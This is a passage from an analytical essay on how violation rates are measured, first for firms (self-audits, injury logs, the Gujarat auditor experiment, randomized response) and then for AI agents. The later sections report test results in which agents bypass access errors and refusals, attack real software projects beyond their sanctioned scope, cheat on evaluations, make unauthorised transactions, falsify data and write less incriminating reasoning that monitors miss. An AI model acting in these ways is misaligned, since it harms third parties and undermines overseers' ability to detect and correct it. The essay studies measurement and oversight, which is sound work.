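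Telle interprets the gap as evasion. Some of it may be ignorance, because a manager who has never heard of a labelling rule will leave missing labels out of a self-audit without intending to deceive. Either way, the agency's records undercount violations. The gap also understates how many violations the self-audits omitted, since the inspectors presumably missed some too.

### Injury logs

American employers must keep a log of work injuries, and federal agencies collect figures from these logs. Leaving out an injury that the rules require employers to record is a violation, though the injury itself is not.

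Rosenman, Kalush and colleagues (2006), in *How Much Work-Related Injury and Illness Is Missed by the Current National Surveillance System?*, checked such figures in Michigan. They matched the injuries and illnesses that employers had reported to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics for 1999 to 2001, by company and person, with other records, including workers' compensation claims. The employers' reports lacked 61% of the cases. Allowing for cases that appeared in none of the records, using capture–recapture, the method for comparing two inspectors' lists, raised the missing share to as much as 68%. The true number of cases was therefore about 2.6 to 3.1 times the reported number.

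A case can be missing without any breach of the recording rules. Some injuries qualify for compensation but do not belong in the log, and the Bureau's survey leaves out some employers.

Other checks were more favourable to employers. Johnson and colleagues cite a comparison of compensation records with the reports that OSHA collected in 2003 to choose workplaces for inspection, which found differences but no systematic under-reporting. OSHA checked a random sample of the responses against employers' logs and imposed large fines for inaccurate ones. Its survey also left out small workplaces, and smaller employers are less likely to report injuries, according to research that Johnson and colleagues summarise.

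Accuracy also depends on the kind of injury. Employers report amputations quite accurately, but often misreport carpal tunnel syndrome or hearing loss, which develop slowly and are hard to trace to a job. Some workers, especially young ones, never tell their employer they were hurt. If a worker tells nobody, the injury is missing from both the log and the compensation records, so comparing the two will not reveal it.

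Li and Singleton (2017), in *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*, doubt that many employers left injuries out of the log to avoid inspection. Employers reported injuries before OSHA set the cutoff for its inspection list, and workplaces did not cluster just below it. When inspectors returned to workplaces within a year, they cited record-keeping violations at only 0.32% of those above the cutoff and 0.35% of those below it.

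These arguments do not rule out general under-reporting. Employers who do not know the cutoff cannot aim just below it, so reported rates would not be expected to cluster there even if employers were dishonest. A dishonest employer could still leave out a few injuries and hope that the lower rate was enough to fall below the cutoff. The citation rates cover only recorded violations, so they would also be low if inspectors seldom compared the log with medical records.

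### Late and missing reports

Suppose 1,000 plants must file a report by 15 February. By that date, 900 have filed, and 45 of them report a violation. Another 60 file late, and 12 of them report a violation. The remaining 40 never file.

| How the agency calculates the rate | Violation rate |
|---|---|
| At the deadline, counting every absent report as compliant | 4.5% |
| At the deadline, leaving absent reports out | 5.0% |
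| After the late reports, leaving absent reports out | 5.9% |
| After the late reports, if all 40 non-filers comply | 5.7% |
| After the late reports, if all 40 non-filers violate | 9.7% |

An analyst can easily count plants that never filed a report as compliant by accident. A database that lists only violations has no entry for plants that complied or for plants that never filed, so dividing the number of violations by the number of plants treats the two groups as the same. Late reports can also distort comparisons between years. If plants with bad results tend to file late, the latest year's violation rate starts low and rises as reports arrive, so an early comparison with last year's complete figures can show an improvement that never happened. The agency should compare both years at the same number of days after the filing deadline.

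Workplaces that don't file reports are not necessarily violators either. Johnson and colleagues had no later injury reports for 15% of the workplaces they followed. The share was 6% among those on the earlier inspection lists that stayed open, kept at least 40 employees and remained in the same industry, so most of the gaps had innocent explanations, such as closure. At the paper mills, high discharges in earlier months did not predict a missing report, and Shimshack and Ward attribute some of the gaps to closed pipes.

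An agency can inspect some of the firms that don't report or that report few problems. Each year OSHA put some workplaces on its inspection list because they had not answered its survey or had reported very low injury rates. Failing to file may itself be a violation, and should be counted separately.

### Voluntary disclosure

Many agencies reward firms that report a violation before an inspector finds it. Under the US Environmental Protection Agency's audit policy, for example, a company that discovers a violation through its own checks, discloses it promptly and corrects it can avoid most or all of the part of the penalty that is based on the violation's seriousness.

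The number of disclosures is a very poor measure of prevalence. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 firms are in violation, 30% of the violators discover it, and 20% of those disclose it. The agency receives 120 disclosures, or 6% of the true number of violators. If it offers better terms and the share of informed firms that disclose doubles, it receives 240, although no firm has changed its conduct. Better internal checks would also raise the count. A firm with a large compliance department may disclose ten violations while a careless competitor discloses none, so ranking firms by disclosures could make the careful firm look worse.

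Disclosures do set a minimum, as long as the violations are real, and they can show an agency a kind of violation it had not thought to look for. The firms that stay silent are probably those with the most expensive repairs or the smallest chance of detection. Telle warns that a shift from inspections towards self-reporting and voluntary disclosure could undermine compliance with environmental rules. (AI developers' disclosures about their own agents, a subject of the next section, are mostly of this voluntary kind.)

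### The Gujarat experiment

An outside auditor should be more reliable than the firm itself, unless the firm can buy the result. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Since 1996, factories there with a high potential for pollution have had to hire an auditor, who visits three times a year and sends the pollution readings to the state's Pollution Control Board.

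Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit. Most were textile plants. The researchers estimated that a proper audit of such a plant cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so auditors often cannot have taken all the required readings. Auditors and factories told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees. The Board thought the audits were useless for enforcement and gave them only a formal review.

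The experiment covered 473 factories near Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. A lottery placed 233 of them under a new system with four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept that auditor.
2. The auditor received a fixed fee, 45,000 rupees in the first year, from a central fund instead of from the factory.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, for the same pollutants and at the same places, typically ten days after the audit.
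4. In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees an audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The other 240 factories kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the engineering colleges also re-measured pollution at some of these factories, and the auditors had no warning that this might happen.

The results were most striking for soot and dust from boiler chimneys. Under the old system, auditors reported 7% of factories above the legal limit, while the re-measurements put 59% above it. Auditors placed 73% of factories between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with 19% in the re-measurements. The colleges also found more very clean factories than the auditors had reported. Apparently many auditors did not measure at all and wrote down a figure low enough to pass and high enough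 to look real.

The 59% is not an estimate for Gujarat as a whole, because the researchers did not choose the old-system factories for re-measurement at random. They gave priority to factories whose auditors also worked under the new system. The comparison between the two readings is still valid, since both come from the same factories.

The share of readings above the legal limit for all pollutants together, in the last season of 2010, shows what the new system changed:

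| Source | Factory hires the auditor | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' reports | 15.5% | 33.1% |
| Independent re-measurement | 44.3% | 38.5% |

(These percentages follow from the researchers' regression estimates.)

The gap between the auditors' reports and the re-measurements shrank from 29 percentage points to 5. The re-measurements suggest that factories under the new system broke the limits slightly less often than the others, although someone who saw only the auditors' reports would conclude that they broke them twice as often.

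The auditors' incentives explain the change in reporting better than their character does. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a factory under the new system. The experiment cannot separate the effects of the new system's four changes, because every factory under it got all four. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus mattered, but the researchers had not randomised its timing.

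About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution again, including at factories that had filed no report. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. Most of this came from water pollution, which fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while the change in air pollution was small and statistically insignificant. The share of readings within the limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The dirtiest factories made most of the reductions but generally stayed above the limits. An honest report put them at the greatest risk, because the Board reserves its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a factory's electricity, for readings far above the limit.

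The effect on pollution is less certain than the effect on the reports. The estimate depends partly on extremely high readings from a few factories under the old system, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces it from 0.21 to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues argue that the extreme readings are genuine, since other measurements at the same factories were also far above average.

Many factories filed no report even when the auditors were honest. Under the old system, 26% of factories filed nothing in the first year and 36% in the second. Under the new one, 30% filed nothing in each year. Some of these factories had closed or changed their products, some disputed that the rule applied to them, and others risked a penalty.

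*Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a report for the study's funder, recommended that the Board assign auditors at random, have outside experts re-check their work and change how they are paid. India has since adopted at least the first recommendation nationally, in the Environment Audit Rules that the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued in August 2025. But the rules leave the amount and payment of audit fees to later guidelines, and their list of auditors' tasks still includes audits that the project's owner assigns. If owners keep negotiating the fee, they could push it below the cost of taking measurements, as happened in Gujarat. Duflo and colleagues expected random assignment to fail unless the fee covered the work.

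### Surveys that protect the respondent

An anonymous survey can reach people who would never report themselves to an agency, but they may not trust the promise of anonymity. In 1965 the statistician Stanley Warner proposed a method called *randomized response*, in which even the interviewer cannot tell what an answer means.

The respondent draws a card and does not show it to anyone. With probability c, the card reads "I have violated the rule", and otherwise it reads "I have not violated the rule". The respondent answers only "yes" or "no" to the statement on the card. If π is the share of violators, the share of yes answers should be

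λ = cπ + (1 − c)(1 − π).

The first term stands for violators who drew the first statement, and the second for compliant people who drew the other one. Solving for π gives

π = (λ − (1 − c)) / (2c − 1).

Suppose c is 75% and 350 of 1,000 respondents answer yes. Then π, the estimated share of violators, is (0.35 − 0.25) / 0.5, or 20%. The interviewer learns little about any one person, since only 43% of those who answer yes are violators.

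This protection makes the estimate less precise. The variance of the estimate is λ(1 − λ) / (n(2c − 1)²), where n is the number of respondents. In the example, the 95% margin of error is 5.9 percentage points. If 1,000 people answered a direct question honestly, the margin would be 2.5 points, so the card method needs about 5,700 respondents to match it. With c at 90%, the margin falls to 3.4 points, but a person who says yes then has a 69% chance of being a violator, and some respondents may work that out. With c at 50%, respondents are fully protected, but their answers can't be used to estimate the violation rate.

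The card method's loss of precision can be worth accepting if people lie when asked directly. If 20% of people are violators and half of them deny it, asking 1,000 people directly gives an estimate of about 10%, with a margin of error of 1.9 points, so the true rate falls outside the range. The card method is hardly usable for rare violations. If 2% of people are violators and c is 75%, a survey of 1,000 people has a margin of error of 5.4 points.

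Randomized response helps only if people trust it and follow the instructions, which researchers can test on people whose true answer they know. In *A Comparison of Randomized Response, Computer-Assisted Self-Interview, and Face-to-Face Direct Questioning*, van der Heijden, van Gils and colleagues (2000) interviewed people whom the authorities had already caught in welfare or unemployment benefit fraud. Neither the respondents nor the interviewers knew that the researchers had this information. A perfect method would have produced an estimate of 100%, but the four methods tested, including two versions of randomized response, produced estimates between 19% and 49%. Both versions of randomized response did better than direct questions from an interviewer or a computer, but even the best missed about half of the fraud.

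Careless answers are also a problem, and researchers can't detect them in a sample made up entirely of offenders, because accidental admissions look the same as honest ones. In Warner's design, if a share r of respondents answer at random and the rest answer truthfully, the estimate becomes (1 − r)π + r/2, where π is the true prevalence. With 10% answering at random and a true prevalence of 2%, the estimate would be 6.8%. A higher estimate from randomized response is therefore not necessarily more accurate. Researchers can check for careless answers by adding a question about something that almost nobody has done.

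### When spot checks make self-reports usable

The best argument for self-reports is their coverage. The paper mills reported every month but were inspected only about 1.5 times a year, so inspections alone would have missed most of what happened there. Some violations are visible only to the firm, such as a discharge at night or a safety check that a supervisor signed without doing it. An agency that gave up self-reports because some are false would lose this information and the chance to punish false statements, which are sometimes easier to prove than the violations themselves.

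A modest number of random checks can correct the rate. Suppose all 10,000 firms in an industry report, and 1,000 of them admit a violation. The agency picks 400 of the 9,000 clean reports at random, inspects those firms and finds violations at 20, or 5%. The estimated prevalence is 10% + 0.9 × 5%, or 14.5%, with a margin of error of 1.9 percentage points. Without the self-reports, 400 random inspections would give a margin of about 3.5 points, and the agency would need some 1,300 inspections to match the smaller one. If no violator had admitted anything, the self-reports would have saved no inspections, but the estimate would still have been unbiased. (All this assumes that the admissions are true and that inspectors find every violation. If they miss some, the 5% needs the usual correction for the detection rate.)

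The checks work only if the agency selects the reports at random, the firm doesn't learn of the visit in time to prepare, and the checker's pay doesn't depend on the firm's goodwill. The visit also has to measure the same thing as the report while the evidence still exists. An inspector who arrives a month after a discharge can't verify it unless a sealed instrument recorded it. The re-measurements in Gujarat met these conditions reasonably well, although a factory's emissions can change within ten days.

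Threatening more audits may not be enough to make firms comply. Telle found no effect on compliance when the Norwegian agency announced more frequent audits, but found that audited firms complied substantially better afterwards. He suggests that the announcement failed because the agency usually responds to a violation with a warning, so firms have little reason to fix anything before an inspector arrives.

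## What current figures on AI agents' violations measure

In one test that OpenAI published in 2026, agents running on its model GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around an access error or a warning in 64% of runs. In another, a monitor flagged serious misconduct by the same model in 0.135% of tasks. As with firms, the measured violation rate depends heavily on the methods used to choose cases and check them for violations.

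The usual unit is the *episode*, one task that an agent carries out from start to finish, with a log of what it did. (Testers often call it a run.) The log gives a checker far more to go on than a restaurant inspector has. The figures come from four kinds of source:

| Kind of figure | How cases are selected | Who detects violations | Denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stress test | Testers build situations likely to provoke a violation | The testers, often with an AI monitor that reads the logs | Test runs |
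| Test of stated rules | Testers write tasks that come with rules | Usually an automated grader | Test runs |
| Monitoring of real work | Users gave the agent the tasks | An AI monitor | Tasks |
| Incident disclosure | Somebody noticed the event and published it | Security staff, victims or the developer | Usually none |

### The July 2026 runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. In July 2026 it gave agents a cybersecurity challenge that they were supposed to solve inside a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it ran the challenge 122 times with seven models, and in 10 runs an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but the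 human maintainer rejected it. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

Agents took unsanctioned action in 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2%, but the rate varied widely between models. Mythos 5, a restricted model made by Anthropic, did so in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21%. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35, or 3%, and the other five models in none of 44. If AISI had left out Mythos 5, the overall rate would have been 1.3%. The runs were also not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. An ordinary margin of error assumes independence, so it would be too narrow here.

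The test conditions were also unusual. AISI had deliberately given agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against dangerous cyber activity. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. OpenAI adds that the prompt named the off-limits systems but gave no rules for using the internet. It is therefore debatable whether all 19 actions broke a stated rule, though GitHub, which hosts the software project, confirmed that some broke its terms of service.

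The 8.2% rate is for this challenge, mix of models and settings. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. Reweighting the results cannot provide that estimate, because ordinary work, such as tidying a spreadsheet, had no chance of being selected for the test.

Detection was probably good. A security alert about unusual traffic started the investigation, and AISI then checked all 122 runs with automated scans and expert reading.

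### The September 2026 simulation

AISI next built a simulated version of the situation and tested newer models in it. The filters were off again, but this time other AI models simulated everything the agent could reach. In September AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's new flagship, carried out unsanctioned attacks of this kind more often than earlier OpenAI models. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none.

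AISI based the scenario on known failures. The agent faced a difficult hacking task, earlier attempts had failed, and internet access seemed to have been left on by mistake. This resembles inspecting a site just after an accident. AISI put each model in the same situation, so the comparison between 29.2% and 6.3% is more informative than either figure alone.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, includes another set of results from AISI's simulation. Astra attacked in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly. (The 12% and the 29.2% presumably come from different sets of runs.) Even 0.4% is a worrying rate for attacks on strangers' software, but since a small change in the instructions reduced the rate thirtyfold, it makes little sense to speak of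 a single violation rate for a model.

Astra also often asked for permission first. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes went ahead. A human supervisor who answered "no" might have prevented some of the attacks, which is another reason not to apply the rate to supervised work.

Figures from tests that begin partway through an episode need to be read with even more care. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic replayed the July episode from a particular point in its log. Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of the replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models. The 83% doesn't account for how often an episode reaches that point. If one episode in a thousand reached it, the rate per episode would be about 0.08%.

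### What stress tests are for

Testers can fairly say that they set out to find failures, not to estimate prevalence. AISI switches off the filters to learn the most a model can do, and it wants to find failures before developers release more capable models widely. Finding rare failures in ordinary use would be slow. If an agent does something dangerous in 1 of 100,000 ordinary episodes, a tester would need about 300,000 random episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing it once. By contrast, AISI needed 122 runs to find behaviour it had not anticipated.

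This reply is right about high rates. They show that a failure is possible and which conditions produce it, and a developer can start fixing it without knowing how common it is.

A stress test can prove that a failure exists, but a low or zero violation rate covers only the situations tested. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from a hacking benchmark and planted an unauthorised shortcut near each one. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the shortcut in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI warns that this result does not show that Astra would respect every limit. In AISI's simulation, which also used difficult hacking tasks, Astra went out of bounds far more often than Sol.

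### Tests with stated rules

Another AISI study, *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, comes closer to measuring a compliance rate. It covers AISI's ordinary tests of hacking skill, in which each task has a defined scope and a set of rules. The study defines cheating as going outside the scope, or doing something the rules forbid, to reach the goal by a shortcut. The tests were meant to measure ability, and nobody prompted the models to cheat.

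All five models tried to cheat in at least some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of runs. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026) reports 475 runs per model, so the margin of error for each of the two OpenAI models is about 3 percentage points, which is too wide to rank them. The true margins are wider if the runs repeat a smaller number of tasks, as is common.

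An AI monitor read the logs and labelled the violations. AISI revised it several times to reduce false positives, then tested it on cases of cheating that people had found by hand. Many graders are tested less thoroughly, but people tend to find the obvious cases, so the monitor probably misses a larger share of all cheating than it missed in the test. AISI treats its results as lower bounds and does not publish the monitor's error rates with them. If the monitor caught 70% of cheating runs and flagged no others, Sol's actual rate would be 18% instead of 12.6%.

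The monitor may also work better on some models than on others. AISI did not have full access to the written reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so it had less evidence of what they were doing. Asking the models did not make up for this, because they did not consistently admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time.

One test in OpenAI's system card is similar to a check of compliance with a company's policy. Agents worked in realistic applications for email, messaging, project management and sales. OpenAI deliberately gave the tasks ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, but each could be completed safely. In one version, the agent also received a *confirmation policy* specifying when to stop and get the user's approval, for example before a purchase.

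| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unwanted outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it should not go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message to outsiders | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

Sol's 38% for transactions is twice its overall rate, so OpenAI must have calculated it from a smaller set of tasks, presumably those in which the agent could buy something, which makes it close to a rate per opportunity. Stating a rule cut Sol's unauthorised transactions by four fifths but made little difference to Astra, which OpenAI had trained to follow such a policy. Only the columns with the policy measure obedience to a written rule, and even those can include unwanted outcomes that don't break it. OpenAI doesn't report the number of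 tasks or an error rate for the grading alongside these results.

In two other tests, the agent had just met an obstacle. When an access error or a content warning blocked the agent, Sol looked for a workaround in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. When a second AI model had refused a command as unsafe, Sol tried again or bypassed the refusal in 5% of runs, and Astra never did. These rates don't measure how often agents meet such obstacles at work.

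Compliance with law is harder to grade than compliance with the purchase confirmation policy, where a grader can check the log to see whether the agent asked before it paid. Anthropic mentions that its model Claude Fable 5 took part in price-fixing during a simulated business exercise and found reasons to justify it. To count such a case in a legal violation rate, a grader would have to decide whether the conduct met a statute's definition of an illegal agreement, and lawyers often disagree about that.

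### Replays of real work

The lowest rates come from tasks that people gave an agent for their own purposes. Before releasing its Astra model, OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. For each task, it kept the earlier conversation and had Astra redo the last turn, while another AI model simulated the results of Astra's actions. A monitor rated each new turn for misconduct on a scale from 0 to 4. Level 3 means conduct that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking or switching off a monitoring system.

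The monitor flagged 34 of Astra's turns (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%) at level 3 or above. It gave milder flags to 13.6% of Astra's turns and 19.5% of Sol's. Counting the milder flags as violations would therefore raise Astra's rate by a factor of more than 200.

These figures come closer to a developer's violation rate for deployed agents than any of the stress tests do, but they come from a simulation of the final turn. The tasks are from OpenAI's own staff, whose work differs from that of its customers, and OpenAI says the results are most useful for judging risk inside the company. It could use only tasks whose files it could reconstruct and in which the agent had used at least one tool. OpenAI has announced that it now monitors all of Astra's tool use for outside customers, so it should also be able to calculate a rate for actual use.

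With so few flags, even a low false-positive rate would greatly inflate the count. If the monitor wrongly flagged 1 in 2,000 harmless turns, 27 of Astra's 34 flags would be false. A person could read all 107 flagged turns in a few days and remove the false ones. To find violations the monitor missed, someone would also have to read a random sample of the turns it passed.

Missed violations also affect the comparison between the two models. The monitor relies partly on a model's *chain of thought*, the written reasoning it produces as it works, and OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there. If the monitor's detection rate for serious violations were half as high for Astra as for Sol, the two models' true violation rates would be almost equal. The difference in detection is probably smaller for the worst conduct, since OpenAI found that highly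 destructive actions can usually be identified without the reasoning. I still expect part of the apparent halving to reflect weaker detection.

Put side by side, the results for the two models look like this:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Looked for a way round a warning or access error | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked a planted shortcut | 55.4% | 0% |
| Unwanted outcome at work, no policy | 18.8% | 3.4% |
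| Unwanted outcome at work, with policy | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Completed an attack in AISI's simulation | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| Retried or bypassed a refused command | 5% | 0% |
| Serious flag in replayed coding work | 0.135% | 0.063% |

Sol's highest rate in this table is nearly 500 times its lowest. Astra's rate is lower than Sol's in every row except AISI's, where it is almost five times as high. OpenAI's claim that Astra is better aligned than Sol has a good deal of support, but mostly from tests that OpenAI designed.

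### Incident disclosures

Incident counts resemble complaint data because they include an event only if someone notices it, traces it to an agent and makes it public. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed a break-in, and OpenAI later confirmed that its agents were responsible. In September Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had entered the country's Medicare statistics portal and accessed non-public files. These organisations had people who could recognise an intrusion, and they were well known enough for the incidents to make news. A similar intrusion at a small firm with no security staff would probably never be counted.

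Disclosures also come in clusters. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) describes further cases that two testing organisations reported on one day in August. AISI has since scanned about 40,000 older transcripts, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. When organisations start to search old logs, the number of known incidents can rise even if agents' behaviour hasn't changed. Anthropic discovered in August an incident that had happened in January, so any count of that winter's incidents made in the spring was too low.

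The unit counted varies from list to list. The AI Incident Database's *Supply chains* page records the July test as one incident, while AISI counts 10 runs and 19 actions. The OECD's monitor classifies news articles as incidents or hazards, and one of its entries, *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026), is about a product launch. A rise in the monitor's entries may therefore only reflect more news about AI.

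Even a complete count of incidents would not show whether the rate per episode had risen or fallen. Suppose incidents rise from 10 to 40 in a year while the number of agent episodes grows from 100 million to 1 billion. The rate then falls by 60%, from 0.1 to 0.04 per million episodes. If the number of episodes had only doubled, the rate would have doubled too.

Anthropic's own search shows how much a violation rate depends on the denominator. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude, its AI model, might have had internet access during a cybersecurity test, and found three incidents involving six runs. After finding a fourth incident in transcripts it had overlooked, it widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from tests unrelated to hacking, and found no other case as serious. Six runs in 141,000 is about 43 per million. With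 the run from the fourth incident, the wider search gives seven in 481 million, or about 0.015 per million, which is roughly 3,000 times lower. The difference arises because most of the added transcripts gave Claude no comparable opportunity, not from anything in its conduct. The most useful denominator would be the number of runs in which the internet was in fact open.

The wider search first scanned transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The search found all four known incidents again. This is reassuring but a weak test, since a method that catches only half of such cases would find all four about 6% of the time. Anthropic also tested new monitors that read the chain of thought after the event. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they treated as true the model's written claim that its surroundings were simulated.

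### When the model recognises the test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It creates a problem similar to that of an announced inspection, except that it can raise or lower the violation rate. A model may behave better because it expects to be graded, or worse because it thinks nothing real is at stake.

Researchers usually measure a model's awareness of being tested by looking for remarks about testing in its chain of thought. In OpenAI's replays, such remarks appeared in 9.6% of Astra's episodes and 2.8% of Sol's, compared with 0.76% in the original work. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model made such a remark, Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, so stated awareness does not explain the gap, though unstated awareness still could.

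Apollo Research, an independent testing organisation, found higher rates in its own scenarios, where Astra mentioned being tested in 41% of samples at one setting and 51% at the setting that allows the most reasoning. In one task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo nevertheless considers Astra's low rates of misbehaviour weak evidence about the model, because it often mentioned being tested and Apollo had only three days for testing. If a model noticed half of its tests and behaved perfectly in those, a measured misbehaviour rate of 5% would mean a rate of 10% in the tests it did not notice.

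More direct evidence comes from experiments that change what the model is told. In July Anthropic said its models had attacked real systems because they mistook them for part of a simulation. It withdrew that explanation in September, after re-running Mythos 5 from points in the log with edited evidence. Making it clearer that the surroundings were real hardly changed what the model did, and only unambiguous proof made it stop. AISI found something similar in its own incident. Repeatedly telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real person unconnected to the test did not reduce the attack rate, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. AISI calls this motivated reasoning, meaning that the model tended to reach whatever conclusion allowed it to continue.

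It would therefore be a mistake to dismiss a bad result just because the model wrote that it was in a simulation. But the finding may not hold for other models. In Anthropic's simulated version of the incident, two newer models took harmful actions in roughly 30% of runs, and only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission to attack. When Anthropic added clues that it lacked permission, the model attacked much less often.

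It is still unclear how Astra's behaviour depends on whether it thinks it is being tested. If it attacks only when it correctly recognises a simulation, the 29.2% rate is a poor guide to what it would do on the real internet. If it holds back when it suspects a test, it could attack more often in the same situation outside testing. AISI was still running follow-up experiments when OpenAI published the system card. Anthropic describes building tests that are representative of a deployed model's behaviour as an open research problem.

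## How to measure an AI agent's compliance rate comparably

An auditor can avoid unrepresentative tests by sampling episodes from existing logs of agents' work for customers. Nobody staged these episodes, so there is no test for an agent to recognise. Before reading any of them, the auditor has to decide which episodes count, which rules apply and what counts as breaking one.

### Episodes, rules and places

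The population might be every episode that one agent completed for customers in Illinois in March. In many of these, the agent had no chance to break a particular rule, so the auditor also needs to count the episodes in which the agent could have broken it. For a privacy rule, these are the episodes in which the agent had access to personal data. The auditor should identify them by the agent's tools, files and permissions, because a definition based on what the agent did would partly select for violations.

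An auditor can't check an episode against an entire legal code, so they need a list of rules that matter for the agent's work, such as those on fraud, unauthorised computer access and privacy. The auditor has to settle this list before drawing the sample. Two agents' compliance rates are comparable only if both agents are checked against the same list, since an auditor using a longer list will count more violations.

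A convention is also needed for which jurisdiction's law applies, since the customer may be in Chicago, the server in Virginia and the recipient of an email in Warsaw. A workable choice is whatever law would bind a person who did the same job from the customer's office, including Polish law if it would apply to that email.

### What counts as a violation

In *Law-Following AI*, a 2025 law review article, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue that AI agents in high-stakes settings should refuse both illegal orders and illegal means of carrying out lawful ones. They are concerned with actions "that would be illegal if performed by humans". Under a test based on this wording, an agent would commit a violation if it did something that would be unlawful for a person in the same role.

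The test has to be hypothetical because the law currently imposes duties on people and organisations, not on programs. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) uses similar wording, covering certain conduct by an AI model that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft "if the conduct had been committed by a human". O'Keefe and colleagues would go further and make agents "legal actors", which have duties but not necessarily rights. Hernandez Delgado's (2025) critique, *The Law-Following AI Framework*, calls this the proposal's central innovation. An auditor can apply the hypothetical test whether or not the law changes in this way.

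The agent's role matters because the same act can be lawful for one person and not for another. For example, recommending shares for a fee can require a licence. The simplest approach is to treat the agent as an employee of the firm that uses it, with the permissions the firm gave it. If the agent opens a payroll file, the auditor asks whether a clerk with the same permissions would have broken the law by opening it.

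### Intent, responsibility and unsettled law

Many rules can be broken by accident, but some offences require a particular state of mind. A false statement about a used car, for instance, is usually fraud only if the seller knew it was false. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest three kinds of evidence about an agent's knowledge and intent: objective signs, such as its instructions and the information it received; its chain of thought; and, eventually, scientific methods for interpreting a model's internal workings. They think courts could weigh these together, and that negligence may sometimes be harder to establish than intent.

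Objective signs are the safest basis for a published rate. If graders look for intent mainly in the chain of thought, a model that writes down less of its reasoning will appear to commit fewer intentional offences. O'Keefe and colleagues advise caution about inferring innocence from a clean chain of thought, because it may not reflect how the model reached its decision. The auditor can publish both how often the agent made a false statement and how often the evidence also showed that it had the correct information.

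Whether a violation occurred is a separate question from who is responsible for it. The user may have asked for the unlawful act, the agent may have chosen unlawful means to carry out a harmless request, or the developer's settings may have caused the violation. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) describes the second case as a "responsibility gap", since it would be unjust to hold a user fully responsible for a crime that the request did not call for. O'Keefe and colleagues stress that giving agents duties would not excuse developers or users. The auditor should count every violation and record its source.

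Without that record, a comparison can favor the agent whose customers make unlawful requests less often. Suppose agent A receives unlawful requests in 2% of its episodes and refuses 90% of them, while agent B receives them in 0.5% and refuses 80%. A's violation rate from such requests is 0.2% and B's is 0.1%, although B is twice as likely to carry out an unlawful request.

Sometimes the law is unclear. O'Keefe and colleagues consider having agents predict how a court would decide, which ties the answer to a recognised authority. They note that prediction is difficult for rules that seldom reach a court, including many that bind the executive branch. Auditors could use the same standard and put cases they cannot predict in a separate "unsettled" category. Counting these as compliant would favour agents that work in new areas of law.

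### Drawing the sample

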